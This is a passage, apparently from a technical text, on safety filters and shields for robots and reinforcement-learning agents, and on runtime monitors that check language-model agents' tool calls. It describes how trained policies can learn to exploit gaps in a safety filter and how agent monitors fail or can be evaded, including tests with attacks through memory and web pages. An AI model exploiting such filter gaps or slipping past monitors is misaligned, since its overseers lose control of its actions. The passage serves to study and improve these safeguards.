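| Filter using images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6.4% |
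| Filter using exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 8.6% |

These results fall far short of what a safety system would need. In the wiping task, the image-based filter prevented about one in seven collisions but also reduced useful work by about nine tenths. Giving the filter exact positions reduced collisions further but barely improved the wiping, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

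The filter distinguished between objects. In separate tests, the robot drove towards either the forbidden object or one the instruction didn't mention. In the grabbing tests, it touched the forbidden object in 26 per cent of runs and the permitted one in 74 per cent. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, the collision rate for the forbidden object rose to 52 per cent.

In a third task, the instruction named the block the robot should pick up next, but its controller always reached for the nearest one. Without a filter, the robot never followed the required order. With the image-based filter, it picked up only correct blocks in 80 per cent of runs with three blocks and 64 per cent with four, although it never completed a four-block stack. An instruction to grasp the red cube is closer to a goal than to a safety rule, so here the filter replaced the controller's goal one action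 at a time.

Training required someone to define a collision, and Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator. They tested 11 existing vision-language models in the hope that these could recognize violations from images, but the best caught only 56.4 per cent, and several labelled nearly every scene as safe. The filter also does not guarantee safety.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending such filters to conversation. In its hypothetical example, an AI system changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user can choose the wrong one. Violations are hard to recognize in images, which suggests that recognizing dangerous sentences would also need careful testing.

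### Does filtering cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can become as good as the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays in place after training. This contradicts many researchers' assumption that a filter necessarily limits how well an agent can ever perform.

With a perfect filter, the best achievable return equals that of the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy behaves the same with the filter as without it, and training can in principle find it. The filter also replaces every unsafe action, so no policy that runs through it can do better than the best safe one.

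This requires several assumptions:

- The filter intervenes if and only if an action could take the system out of the largest safe set.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment and the rewards follow rules that don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind.

The first assumption is the most demanding. The barrier function with α = 0.5 violates it, because at 3 m from the wall it blocks speeds between 1 and 2 m/s even though the robot could still brake in time. A robot that starts there at 2 m/s and brakes at full strength reaches the 1-metre line in 2 seconds. Under the barrier function, the robot needs 6 seconds to come within 10 cm of that line, and training cannot shorten this.

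The theorem also compares the agent only with other safe policies. If the fastest route runs through a forbidden area, as in Sue and colleagues' car task, the return still drops. "Safe" here means a failure probability of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover shields that allow a small risk.

The agent doesn't need to know about the filter during training, so when the filter replaces an action, the agent may record the result under the action it proposed. The previous chapter warned against this, but under the theorem it is harmless because the filter stays in place after training.

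Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In one, a small car drives to a goal while avoiding pillars and walls. In the other, it circles at high speed inside a square wall. They compared two filters with two methods that only discourage violations, running each five times. The first filter simulated a fallback before every action, much like model predictive shielding, and allowed no violations. The second relied on learned values alone and allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter.

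Both filters led to final returns at least as high as those of the other methods. On the circling task, the fallback-checking filter also made training faster and led to the highest return. The theorem can't explain the higher return, because a filter never raises the best achievable return. The other methods had presumably not found their best policies, and the filter may have helped by preventing crashes that would have wasted training time.

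These tasks suit filtering unusually well, because the car is safe whenever it stands still and the filter can use the simulator as its model. The same kind of fallback check stopped agents from reaching their goals in Banerjee and colleagues' rotating walls and Kim and colleagues' hallway. Those failures are consistent with the theorem, since neither filter was perfect, but they show that a filter can be completely safe and still far too restrictive for the optimality result to apply. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available.

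### Clipping the goal or filtering the speed

The robot by the wall shows how these filters differ from goal clipping. Suppose it is 3 m away, must stay at least 1 m away, and receives a request to drive right up to the wall. Its controller sets the speed and tends to overshoot a target by a quarter of the distance the robot moves.

Clipping the goal moves the stopping point to 1 m from the wall. The robot then has 2 m to travel, overshoots by half a metre and comes within 0.5 m of the wall before it returns. Its final position is acceptable, but it gets too close to the wall on the way there.

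Filtering the speed keeps the robot from crossing the 1-metre line, whatever speed the controller commands. But the controller's target is still the wall, so the robot ends up just short of the line while the controller keeps commanding forward motion that the filter blocks. A planner that waits for the robot to reach its target will wait forever.

| Restriction | Closest distance to the wall | Can the controller reach its target? |
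|---|---|---|
| Goal clipped to 1 m | 0.5 m | Yes, after overshooting |
| Speed filtered | Never below 1 m | No, the target is still the wall |
| Both | Never below 1 m | Yes, within a small tolerance |

With a better controller, the first two can produce the same motion. Suppose the controller sets the speed to half the remaining distance, in metres per second. With the goal clipped to 1 m, the robot drives at 0.5(x − 1). Without the clip, the controller outputs 0.5x, and a barrier filter with α = 0.5 reduces this to 0.5(x − 1). If the controller used a different proportion, the robot would still approach the same point under both methods, but generally at different speeds.

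More generally, one restriction can replace the other when the controller doesn't overshoot, the whole path to the clipped goal is safe, and the filtered motion would lead to the same place. The pillar example fails the last condition. A target behind the pillar is a safe place to stop, so a check on the target's position doesn't change the target, but the speed filter leaves the robot stuck in front of the pillar.

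A reference governor does some of both jobs because it adjusts a goal based on the path the goal would produce. It would give the overshooting robot a first stopping point of 1.4 m, as it held back the swinging crane load.

A system needs both restrictions when people can request unachievable goals and nobody can be sure how the machine will move towards an achievable one. FaSTrack, a method that Bansal and colleagues describe, combines them. A fast planner chooses a path using a simplified model, and a safety controller guarantees that the real vehicle never strays from this path by more than a known distance. If that distance were 0.3 m, the planner could allow for the largest deviation by letting the robot stop no closer than 1.3 m from the wall.

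Adding a filter can also make a goal check out of date. At 4 m/s, the robot would cover the 2 m to the line in half a second. With the barrier filter, it needs 6 seconds to get within 10 cm of it. A check trained on unfiltered runs might therefore accept a one-second deadline that the filtered robot cannot meet. The designer should choose the filter first, then estimate which goals the robot can achieve with the filter running.

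## How feasibility and safety estimates fail

A goal check is an estimate from limited data, so it can be wrong even if its designer trained it with the right filter running. More data can correct some errors, but others come from how the system uses its estimates and can get worse when it searches harder or acts more cautiously.

### Searching until something passes

Suppose ten goals all have a true value of 0, and a model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because picking the highest estimate favours goals with large positive errors. The Elastic Decision Transformer risks the same kind of overestimate when it keeps the history length with the highest estimated return.

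A search for any acceptable goal has the same problem. Suppose every candidate is infeasible and the check wrongly passes each one 5 per cent of the time, independently. The probability of at least one false pass among 100 candidates is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

SALT, the system that suggests alternative goals to a robot's user, draws 100 candidates at a time and picks the one closest to the request that passes its feasibility check. This can favour infeasible goals that pass by mistake. Suppose the 20 nearest candidates are infeasible, the other 80 are feasible, and the check wrongly passes 5 per cent of infeasible goals. If its errors are independent, at least one of the nearest 20 passes in 64 per cent of searches, and SALT then picks an infeasible goal over all the feasible ones. Errors on neighbouring goals are probably similar, so the real figure would be lower.

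A safety margin reduces this risk. Suppose a goal needs a value above 0 to be feasible, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. If the system requires an estimate of at least 1.64, a goal with a true value of exactly 0 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. With 100 such goals, keeping the chance that any of them passes at 5 per cent requires a margin of 3.29, about twice as large. The larger margin also blocks many more good goals. A goal with a true value of 2 would pass 64 per cent of the time with the smaller margin and 10 per cent with the larger one.

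Another remedy is to estimate the winner again with fresh data. In the example with ten goals, the new estimate would average 0, the correct value. A second network helps less if it learned from the same data, because both networks may have the same gaps.

Selection may also explain a result in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety filter. The filter uses a critic, a network that predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, and a second network that normally corrects the action in one step. When the researchers replaced the second network with a search through 1,025 random actions for the closest one the critic approved, safety in a simulated driving task fell from 100 to 96.88 per cent. The search was also 18 times slower. The paper doesn't establish the cause, and safety didn't fall in a simpler task.

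### Estimates from other data or another policy

Distribution shift occurs when a system uses an estimate in situations unlike those that produced it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. Its world model, a network that predicts the results of actions from images, had no training data in which the car entered the rectangle. For such a drive, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the rectangle.

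Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar wouldn't catch the error, because the safe place is familiar. Seo and colleagues therefore check the combination of the current state and the action. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that the networks already expect. The filter then uses the margin

min{safety margin, κ(ε − u)},

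where u is the disagreement, ε is the highest permitted disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. A negative result counts as a failure, so the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it does from known hazards. The networks may still agree on a wrong prediction, particularly since they all learn from the same data.

A feasibility estimate can go out of date within a single episode. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues built a game in which an agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. The agent can't drop either item, so a target state in which it has no sword becomes impossible once it picks the sword up. The agent's planner may still propose that target, along with states that could never occur, such as a map without the agent on it.

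A common way to train feasibility estimates is to use targets that the agent reached in earlier episodes. Such data contain no impossible targets, so collecting more of the same doesn't teach a network to reject them. Zhao and colleagues add the planner's own proposals and states from other episodes. Their network learns the number of steps to each target with the rule

steps from this state ← 1 + steps from the next state.

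The step count is zero at the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. If a target is unreachable, the agent never reaches a state where the count is zero, so each update raises the estimate. An initial estimate of 5 steps becomes 6, then 7, until it is high enough for the agent to reject the target. Zhao and colleagues report that this method substantially reduced planning mistakes in several kinds of agent. But feasibility depends on the policy as well as the state and the target, so the network has to keep learning if the policy changes.

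### Policies that learn where the filter is wrong

Training can also lead a policy towards a filter's errors. Suppose a filter wrongly approves one of 1,000 shortcuts, and that shortcut saves the delivery robot ten minutes. A robot that picks shortcuts at random takes the dangerous one 0.1 per cent of the time, but a policy trained for speed may learn to take it every day. The average error rate that engineers measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the risk afterwards.

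This can't happen with the perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem, because that filter has no errors to find. Adapting to a learned filter can be good or bad for safety. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a policy trains with the same filter it will be deployed with and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. If the filter had a gap that led to higher rewards, the same training could teach the policy to use it.

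FAITH directly tests whether a policy can learn to exploit a safety filter's errors. In one task, a simulated object moves along a line and is safe between positions −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so training strongly favours getting past the filter. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it. The policy stayed safe in 99.98 per cent of the episodes in which safety was possible. In the driving task, a new policy was safe in every episode.

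FAITH trains its filter with a penalty for predicted harm. Reducing the maximum penalty to a quarter of its value weakened the filter and lowered safety in the line task from 100 to 0.01 per cent, while the average return rose from −220.64 to −208.23. The same change lowered safety in the driving task only to 95.31 per cent, so a filter that is adequate in one task may be far too weak in another.

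Engineers can keep training the filter on the situations the policy reaches as it changes. FAITH does this and also keeps old examples of failure. It sometimes runs a backup policy to give the critic data on that policy's actions. Without these backup runs, safety on the line averaged 83.87 per cent over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 27.92, which is consistent with two fully safe runs and one that was safe only about half the time. A policy may find a new gap whenever it trains further, so engineers need to test it with its filter after every update.

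### Hazards missing from the specification

An accurate estimate can still answer the wrong question. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a deliberately simplified example of an agent that must never move below position 0 on a line. Their rule forbids steps below −1 whenever the agent's position is below 1. But an agent at 0.5 can take a step of −0.8, which the rule allows, and end up at −0.3. The correct rule would require

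position + step ≥ 0.

A test of whether the agent always has an allowed action wouldn't reveal the mistake, because standing still satisfies both rules.

A specification can also leave out part of what people mean by harm. In FAITH's main experiment, a humanoid robot has to keep its body out of a region that represents a person. The critic predicts how far any part of the robot will enter that region, but not the force of an impact or the likely injury. A light touch and a heavy blow can therefore count as equally harmful, even if the critic predicts depth accurately.

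Seo and colleagues' disagreement test partly protects against hazards nobody listed. In one of their examples, a robot plays Jenga after training on data that contain few of the ways the tower can fall. The test helps only if a hazard makes the situation look unfamiliar. A clean glass door may look like an ordinary open corridor in a camera image, and the networks would all predict that the way is clear. A different sensor, such as sonar, could detect the door, but a stricter disagreement threshold on the same images probably wouldn't help.

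### When nothing passes

Sometimes two reasonable rules leave no allowed action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues tested shields for a robot that finds its way without a map. Their first rule forbids collisions, and their second forbids returning to a recently visited region, to prevent endless loops. If the robot enters a dead end, driving forward would break the first rule, and staying put or turning back would break the second.

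Kim, Corsi and colleagues look for such conflicts before anyone uses the robot. Their program checks whether, for every possible observation and recent history, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If the check fails, the designer has to change the design, for example by letting the robot back out of dead ends. The check relies on a correct model of the movements that affect safety. A push that the model leaves out can still put the robot in a state where a violation is unavoidable.

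The object on the line can start in such a state. Suppose it is at 0.9, moving outwards at a speed of 0.8, and can brake at no more than 1. It needs a distance of 0.8²/2 = 0.32 to stop, so it will reach at least 1.22. Braking at half strength would take it to 1.54. Both actions break the limit, but full braking does much less harm. A filter that only looks for the closest safe action cannot rank one above the other.

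FAITH handles both cases with one formula. It trains the filter to minimize

(change to the action)² + λ × max{0, predicted peak harm + δ},

where δ is a safety margin and λ is the penalty that Zhang and colleagues reduced in the earlier test. If some action is predicted to be safe, a large λ leads the filter to a safe action close to the original. If none is, it leads the filter close to the action with the least predicted harm. With exact optimization, the remaining difference in predicted harm is at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For actions from −1 to 1, D is 2, so a λ of 400 limits the difference to 0.01. This bound doesn't cover errors in the predictions themselves.

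On the line, FAITH's average peak harm from unsafe starts was 0.1499, the same as the mathematically best controller's. Zhang and colleagues then tested a simulated humanoid that was pushed near the protected region. The comparison method applied a barrier function to a simplified model of the robot, with α controlling how late it intervened. The last column shows how far the robot entered the region on average, presumably in metres, in episodes where every method failed.

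| Method | Safe episodes | Return | Average penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier function, α = 0 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier function, α = 1 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

After a strong push, FAITH's robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person, which explains its lower return. FAITH's advantage in penetration over the barrier functions was small compared with the standard deviation between episodes, which was 0.184. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the behaviour on a real robot but didn't measure how often it worked.

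A fallback policy is the main alternative. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a nearby action that its critic rates as safe and switches to a learned fallback if it finds none. Engineers can test a fallback separately, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But a fallback designed to prevent accidents may not be the best way to limit damage once one is unavoidable.

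Stopping is even simpler, and it suits a robot that hasn't started its task, but a humanoid in the middle of a fall has no way to stop. Kim, Corsi and colleagues point out more generally that there isn't always a default safe action in complex, changing environments.

These responses can be combined. An advance check can remove conflicts between rules, a fallback can take over in states where engineers have shown it to be safe, and a least-harm filter can handle the rest. The filter should alert an operator when it predicts that no action is safe. FAITH doesn't switch modes in such cases, so the operator might not otherwise notice.

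### False blocks that never get corrected

Suppose the delivery robot tries every new route five times and drops any route that fails once. A route that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least once in those trials. If it does, the robot never uses it again and so never learns that the route is good. If the robot keeps a bad route by mistake, later failures will reveal the error. Data from normal operation therefore tend to correct false passes, though only after some accidents, but leave false blocks in place.

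False blocks can also reduce safety. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent that wrongly rejects feasible targets may turn to riskier ones. For example, if the delivery robot rules out a safe bridge after one unlucky delay, it may have to take a busier road.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to relax caution gradually. The method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the robot from initial data and trains a filter to avoid both failures and situations where the model is too uncertain. The robot then collects data within those limits. The new data make the model more certain near the edge of the familiar region, so the next filter lets the robot go a little further.

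Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole and has to reach a goal far from any of the initial data. The familiar region grew enough for the cart to reach the goal, with at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the region grew less and performance stopped improving, which they regard as a limitation of the method in high-dimensional problems. In both tasks, a similar method without a filter earned higher returns, but Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as any other method tested.

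The uncertainty threshold must leave room for learning. If the filter allowed only situations the model already predicts perfectly, the robot would collect no useful data. Even with a looser threshold, the robot may never reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous or unfamiliar one. To find such regions, engineers can try some of the blocked goals in a simulator or under supervision, or allow some unprotected exploration, as Brorholt and colleagues did.

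### Bounds from Gaussian processes

A filter can also adjust its margin to the amount of data available for each prediction, as Wachi and colleagues' search for cost targets does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to predict how a machine will move. Its shield checks each action by simulating a backup controller, much like model predictive shielding. But at every simulated step, the shield calculates a region that should contain the machine's true state, and the whole region has to pass the check. With a tolerance of one failure in 10,000, the region extends about 3.72 standard deviations from the predicted state.

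The guarantee holds only if someone supplies the backup controller and a correct set of states in which it can keep the machine safe. The Gaussian processes must also be well calibrated, meaning that their errors are no larger than their stated uncertainty implies, and the predicted states must follow a roughly normal distribution. The guarantee was weakest early in training, when the models were not yet well calibrated and the agents broke safety rules.

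By the end of training, the shield prevented every violation in ten simulated tasks. It had the highest or joint-highest return of the fully safe methods in seven of them, although two of those methods knew the machine's exact dynamics. But on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The return of 1,000 was just the reward for staying upright throughout the episode. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that such machines need better backup controllers and larger verified safe sets.

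The theory guaranteed only a 90 per cent chance of a safe episode on Hopper, because the shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps.

### Separate data for building and certifying a safe set

Selection error can also undermine a safe set that engineers learn from data. An algorithm may try many possible sets and keep one that looks safe partly because of chance patterns in the data. If engineers then test the set on the same data, those patterns will help it pass.

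Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, avoid this with two independent datasets. Their target is a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method works like this:

1. Use the first dataset to find a candidate set.
2. Fix the candidate and collect a second dataset, with fresh starts and a policy that doesn't depend on anything learned from the first.
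3. Calculate a cautious lower bound on the probability of staying inside the candidate from each of its states.
4. Accept the candidate only if the bound is at least 1 − ε everywhere in the set.

With a confidence level of 95 per cent, an unsafe candidate passes at most 5 per cent of the time, regardless of how the first step searched. But more than 5 per cent of the accepted candidates can be unsafe. If 90 of 100 candidates are unsafe, up to 4.5 of them would pass on average. If all ten safe candidates also passed, almost a third of the accepted candidates would be unsafe.

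Engineers also can't reuse the second dataset if its results influence the next candidate. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend new certification data for every update, or a separate statistical argument that accounts for repeated tests. Even with new data, if ten unsafe candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will be falsely certified.

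The certificate also assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. If the chosen features don't describe the real system well enough, separate datasets won't correct the error.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested shields of this kind on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They ran two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each. With the shield, the share of runs without a violation rose from 30 to 100 per cent for both algorithms. The share that reached the goal rose from 76.7 to 93.3 per cent for DQN but fell from 76.7 to 66.7 per cent for SARSA. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield sometimes blocked the fast movements the car needed, but the fall amounts to only three runs and could be chance. Thirty runs without a violation are also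 compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 12 per cent.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns past errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts its capacity on 99 days that played no part in training. For each day, the operator subtracts the true capacity from the prediction and then sorts the 99 errors. For 90 per cent coverage, the operator uses the error at rank

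(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

If the 90th smallest error is 6 parcels, a new prediction of 70 becomes a limit of 64.

This works if the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In at least 90 per cent of cases, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, and the robot can deliver at least 64 parcels.

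The 90 per cent is an average, and the true coverage for any one set of 99 days typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points. Coverage may also vary between conditions. If a fifth of days are wet, a limit that holds on every dry day but only half the wet ones still has 90 per cent coverage overall. Higher coverage requires more data, with at least 9 errors needed for 90 per cent and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent.

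Successive moments in a robot's movement aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before. Ten runs of 100 steps therefore don't provide 1,000 separate tests. Seo and colleagues give each run a single score based on how much their networks disagree, and use these scores to set the disagreement threshold ε. They assume that whole runs are independent and come from the same source as the training data.

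Their guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't limit how often the filter mistakes unfamiliar situations for familiar ones, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar situations but also interrupt more normal ones.

Selection breaks exchangeability even if nothing else changes. Suppose the robot has ten equally good routes, and a 90 per cent limit is valid for each one separately. If the robot always takes the route with the highest prediction, it takes the one with the largest overestimate. With independent errors, the limit for that route holds only if all ten hold, which has a probability of

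0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The operator could raise the coverage for each route to 99 per cent, which would bring the probability for the chosen route back to about 90 per cent. With 99 past errors, the margin would then be the largest of them. A less wasteful remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure. On each calibration day, the robot chooses a route as it normally would, and the operator records only that route's error. The 99 errors then come from routes chosen in the same way as the new one.

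Distribution shift breaks exchangeability too. Suppose the robot's battery wears out and every overestimate grows by 4 parcels. The margin of 6 now covers only errors that would previously have been 2 or less. If about half of the calibration errors were that small, coverage falls from 90 to about 50 per cent. New calibration data can restore coverage, but the operator first has to notice the change, probably after several failed deliveries.

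Clipping can make such data hard to collect. If the robot receives a goal of 64 parcels and stops when it has delivered them, the operator learns that its capacity was at least 64 but not whether it was 65 or 80. The operator can still tell when the limit was too high, because the robot falls short of it, but recalibrating fully would require letting the robot deliver as many parcels as it safely can on some days.

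## Runtime limits on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model chooses the actions. The model reads a request and writes a tool call, such as a command to send an email or run some code. The program carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Other software can inspect each call before it runs, much as a shield inspects a robot's actions. But most of the calculations behind shields and goal clipping need information about these agents that nobody has.

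### No model and no distance

A language-model agent's state includes its conversation so far and every file, website and account it can reach, whereas a robot's state may consist of a few positions and speeds. The agent's actions include any text it can write, and small differences in that text can matter a great deal. For example, a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a few characters from one that deletes a whole disk.

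Probabilistic shields require a known model of the dynamics that affect safety, but nobody has a reliable model of what follows each action a language-model agent takes. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that these agents' environments inherently violate the assumption that such dynamics are known. They add that designers can't list all possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't establish that an agent is safe.

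Goal clipping is also hard to apply to requests because there is no natural measure of distance between them. If an agent is not allowed to pay $5,000 to a new supplier, it could pay $500 instead, pay a known supplier, or draft the payment for a manager to approve. There is no formula for deciding which of these is closest to what the user wants.

Existing systems therefore reduce the state to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. They differ mainly in where the questions come from and how the system answers them.

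### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language, also called AgentSpec, for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after the action's result comes back and when the agent finishes its task.

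When an agent is about to break a rule, the system can stop it, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it choose again. Only stopping the agent and asking the user reliably prevent the original action without further design work, because a predefined action may be unsuitable and the model may choose badly again.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 750 requests for risky code, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The paper's headline figure is over 90 per cent, and the rate is 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

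In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced success on safe tasks only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. They also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds, while a typical coding task took 25 seconds. But people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that were tested, so the results are weak evidence about unforeseen risks.

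Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household agent, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the risky actions. One rule missed a kettle full of wine on a stove, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant. For code, the generated rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs. Some rules failed because they recognized only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples.

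### Rules extracted from policy documents

Many organizations have written policies that they would need to turn into checkable rules. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to do this. The model extracts individual policies from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and translates each into temporal logic, the kind of formal language that classical shields use. It then splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. People can correct the result before the system groups the rules by the actions they concern.

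When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It answers the yes-or-no questions in those rules by searching the agent's history, querying a smaller model or calling a content-moderation service. A program then checks whether the answers satisfy each rule.

The final decision depends on how much the action would lower a safety score. Every rule has a learned weight, and the probability that the system assigns to a situation is proportional to

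exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules).

ShieldAgent allows the action if

probability with the action − probability without it ≥ ε,

where ε sets the tolerance. Suppose an action would break one rule of weight 2 and leave the others satisfied. If the two probabilities add up to 1, they are 0.12 with the action and 0.88 without it. The difference of −0.76 would fail a tolerance of −0.1. If the rule had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05, and the action would pass.

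Chen and colleagues based this test on control barrier functions, treating the answers to the questions as the state and the probability as the barrier function. However, a barrier function permits less loss of safety as a machine nears the boundary of its safe set, whereas ε stays the same. An agent could therefore take many slightly harmful actions in a row. The test also has no model of what the agent can do next, so passing it does not guarantee that a safe action will remain available.

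The paper tests ShieldAgent on recorded runs of a web agent, some of them with attacks through the agent's memory or the pages it visited. ShieldAgent classified about 91 per cent of the runs correctly, with false alarms on 4.8 per cent of the safe ones. GPT-4o, given the policy and asked for a verdict, was right about 75 per cent of the time. The best earlier method, GuardAgent, averaged 83 per cent, so ShieldAgent's gain over it is about 8 percentage points, although the abstract gives the improvement over earlier methods as 11.3 per cent. ShieldAgent took about 32 seconds per run, five times as long as the GPT-4o prompt.

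In a live test, ShieldAgent gave the web agent feedback after each step. The share of successfully completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 46.8 to 65.3 per cent on a shopping site and from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on GitLab, a site for managing code.

Errors in the rules themselves could cause some violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. ShieldAgent uses a different language, but a mistranslation there would also make the system enforce the wrong rule.

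### Estimating what the agent will do next

AgentSpec and ShieldAgent judge an agent's current action. *ProbGuard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, presents a monitor that estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later. The monitor records the agent at work, describes each moment by the answers to a few questions, and counts how often one set of answers follows another. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving between states.

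Suppose an agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it has a 70 per cent chance of switching the stove off, which ends the danger, a 20 per cent chance of leaving the room and a 10 per cent chance of staying. Once out of the room, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away too long. If k is the risk of an accident from the kitchen and a the risk from outside it, then

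k = 0.2a + 0.1k and a = 0.6k + 0.4,

so k is about 0.10 and a about 0.46. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of remaining safe is below a threshold. At 0.7, it would intervene when the agent leaves the kitchen. At 0.9, it would already intervene in the kitchen, because the chance there is 0.897, and the agent could hardly cook at all.

This is a form of reachability analysis for an agent that writes text. The safe set contains the states whose estimated chance of staying safe meets the threshold. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the best possible control, whereas this estimate describes what the particular agent tends to do.

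In tests on household tasks by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

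Without a monitor, the unsafe runs and the completed tasks add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that unsafe runs did not count as completed. If so, every version of the monitor reduced the number of tasks the agent completed safely, and many of the stopped runs would have ended well.

ProbGuard also monitored a driving system in simulation. It gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe test run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision. The shortest would have been useless because each check takes about a tenth of a second.

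With enough recorded runs, the method's estimate of the chance of staying safe is statistically guaranteed to be close to the true chance. Keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. More runs wouldn't help if the chosen questions left out something important, such as a promise the agent made ten steps earlier.

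### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what any monitor can guarantee if it sees each proposed action before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. The theory requires the monitor to prevent every policy violation without ever altering the behaviour of an agent that would have obeyed the policy anyway.

A gate that receives correct answers to its questions can do both under two conditions. First, the policy must be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many actions. Second, the gate must have enough memory and the right questions to recognize each violation just before it happens. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions because the gate can keep a running total for each recipient. A rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission also meets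 them.

A runtime gate can't properly enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. A designer can avoid this problem by requiring confirmation before payment.

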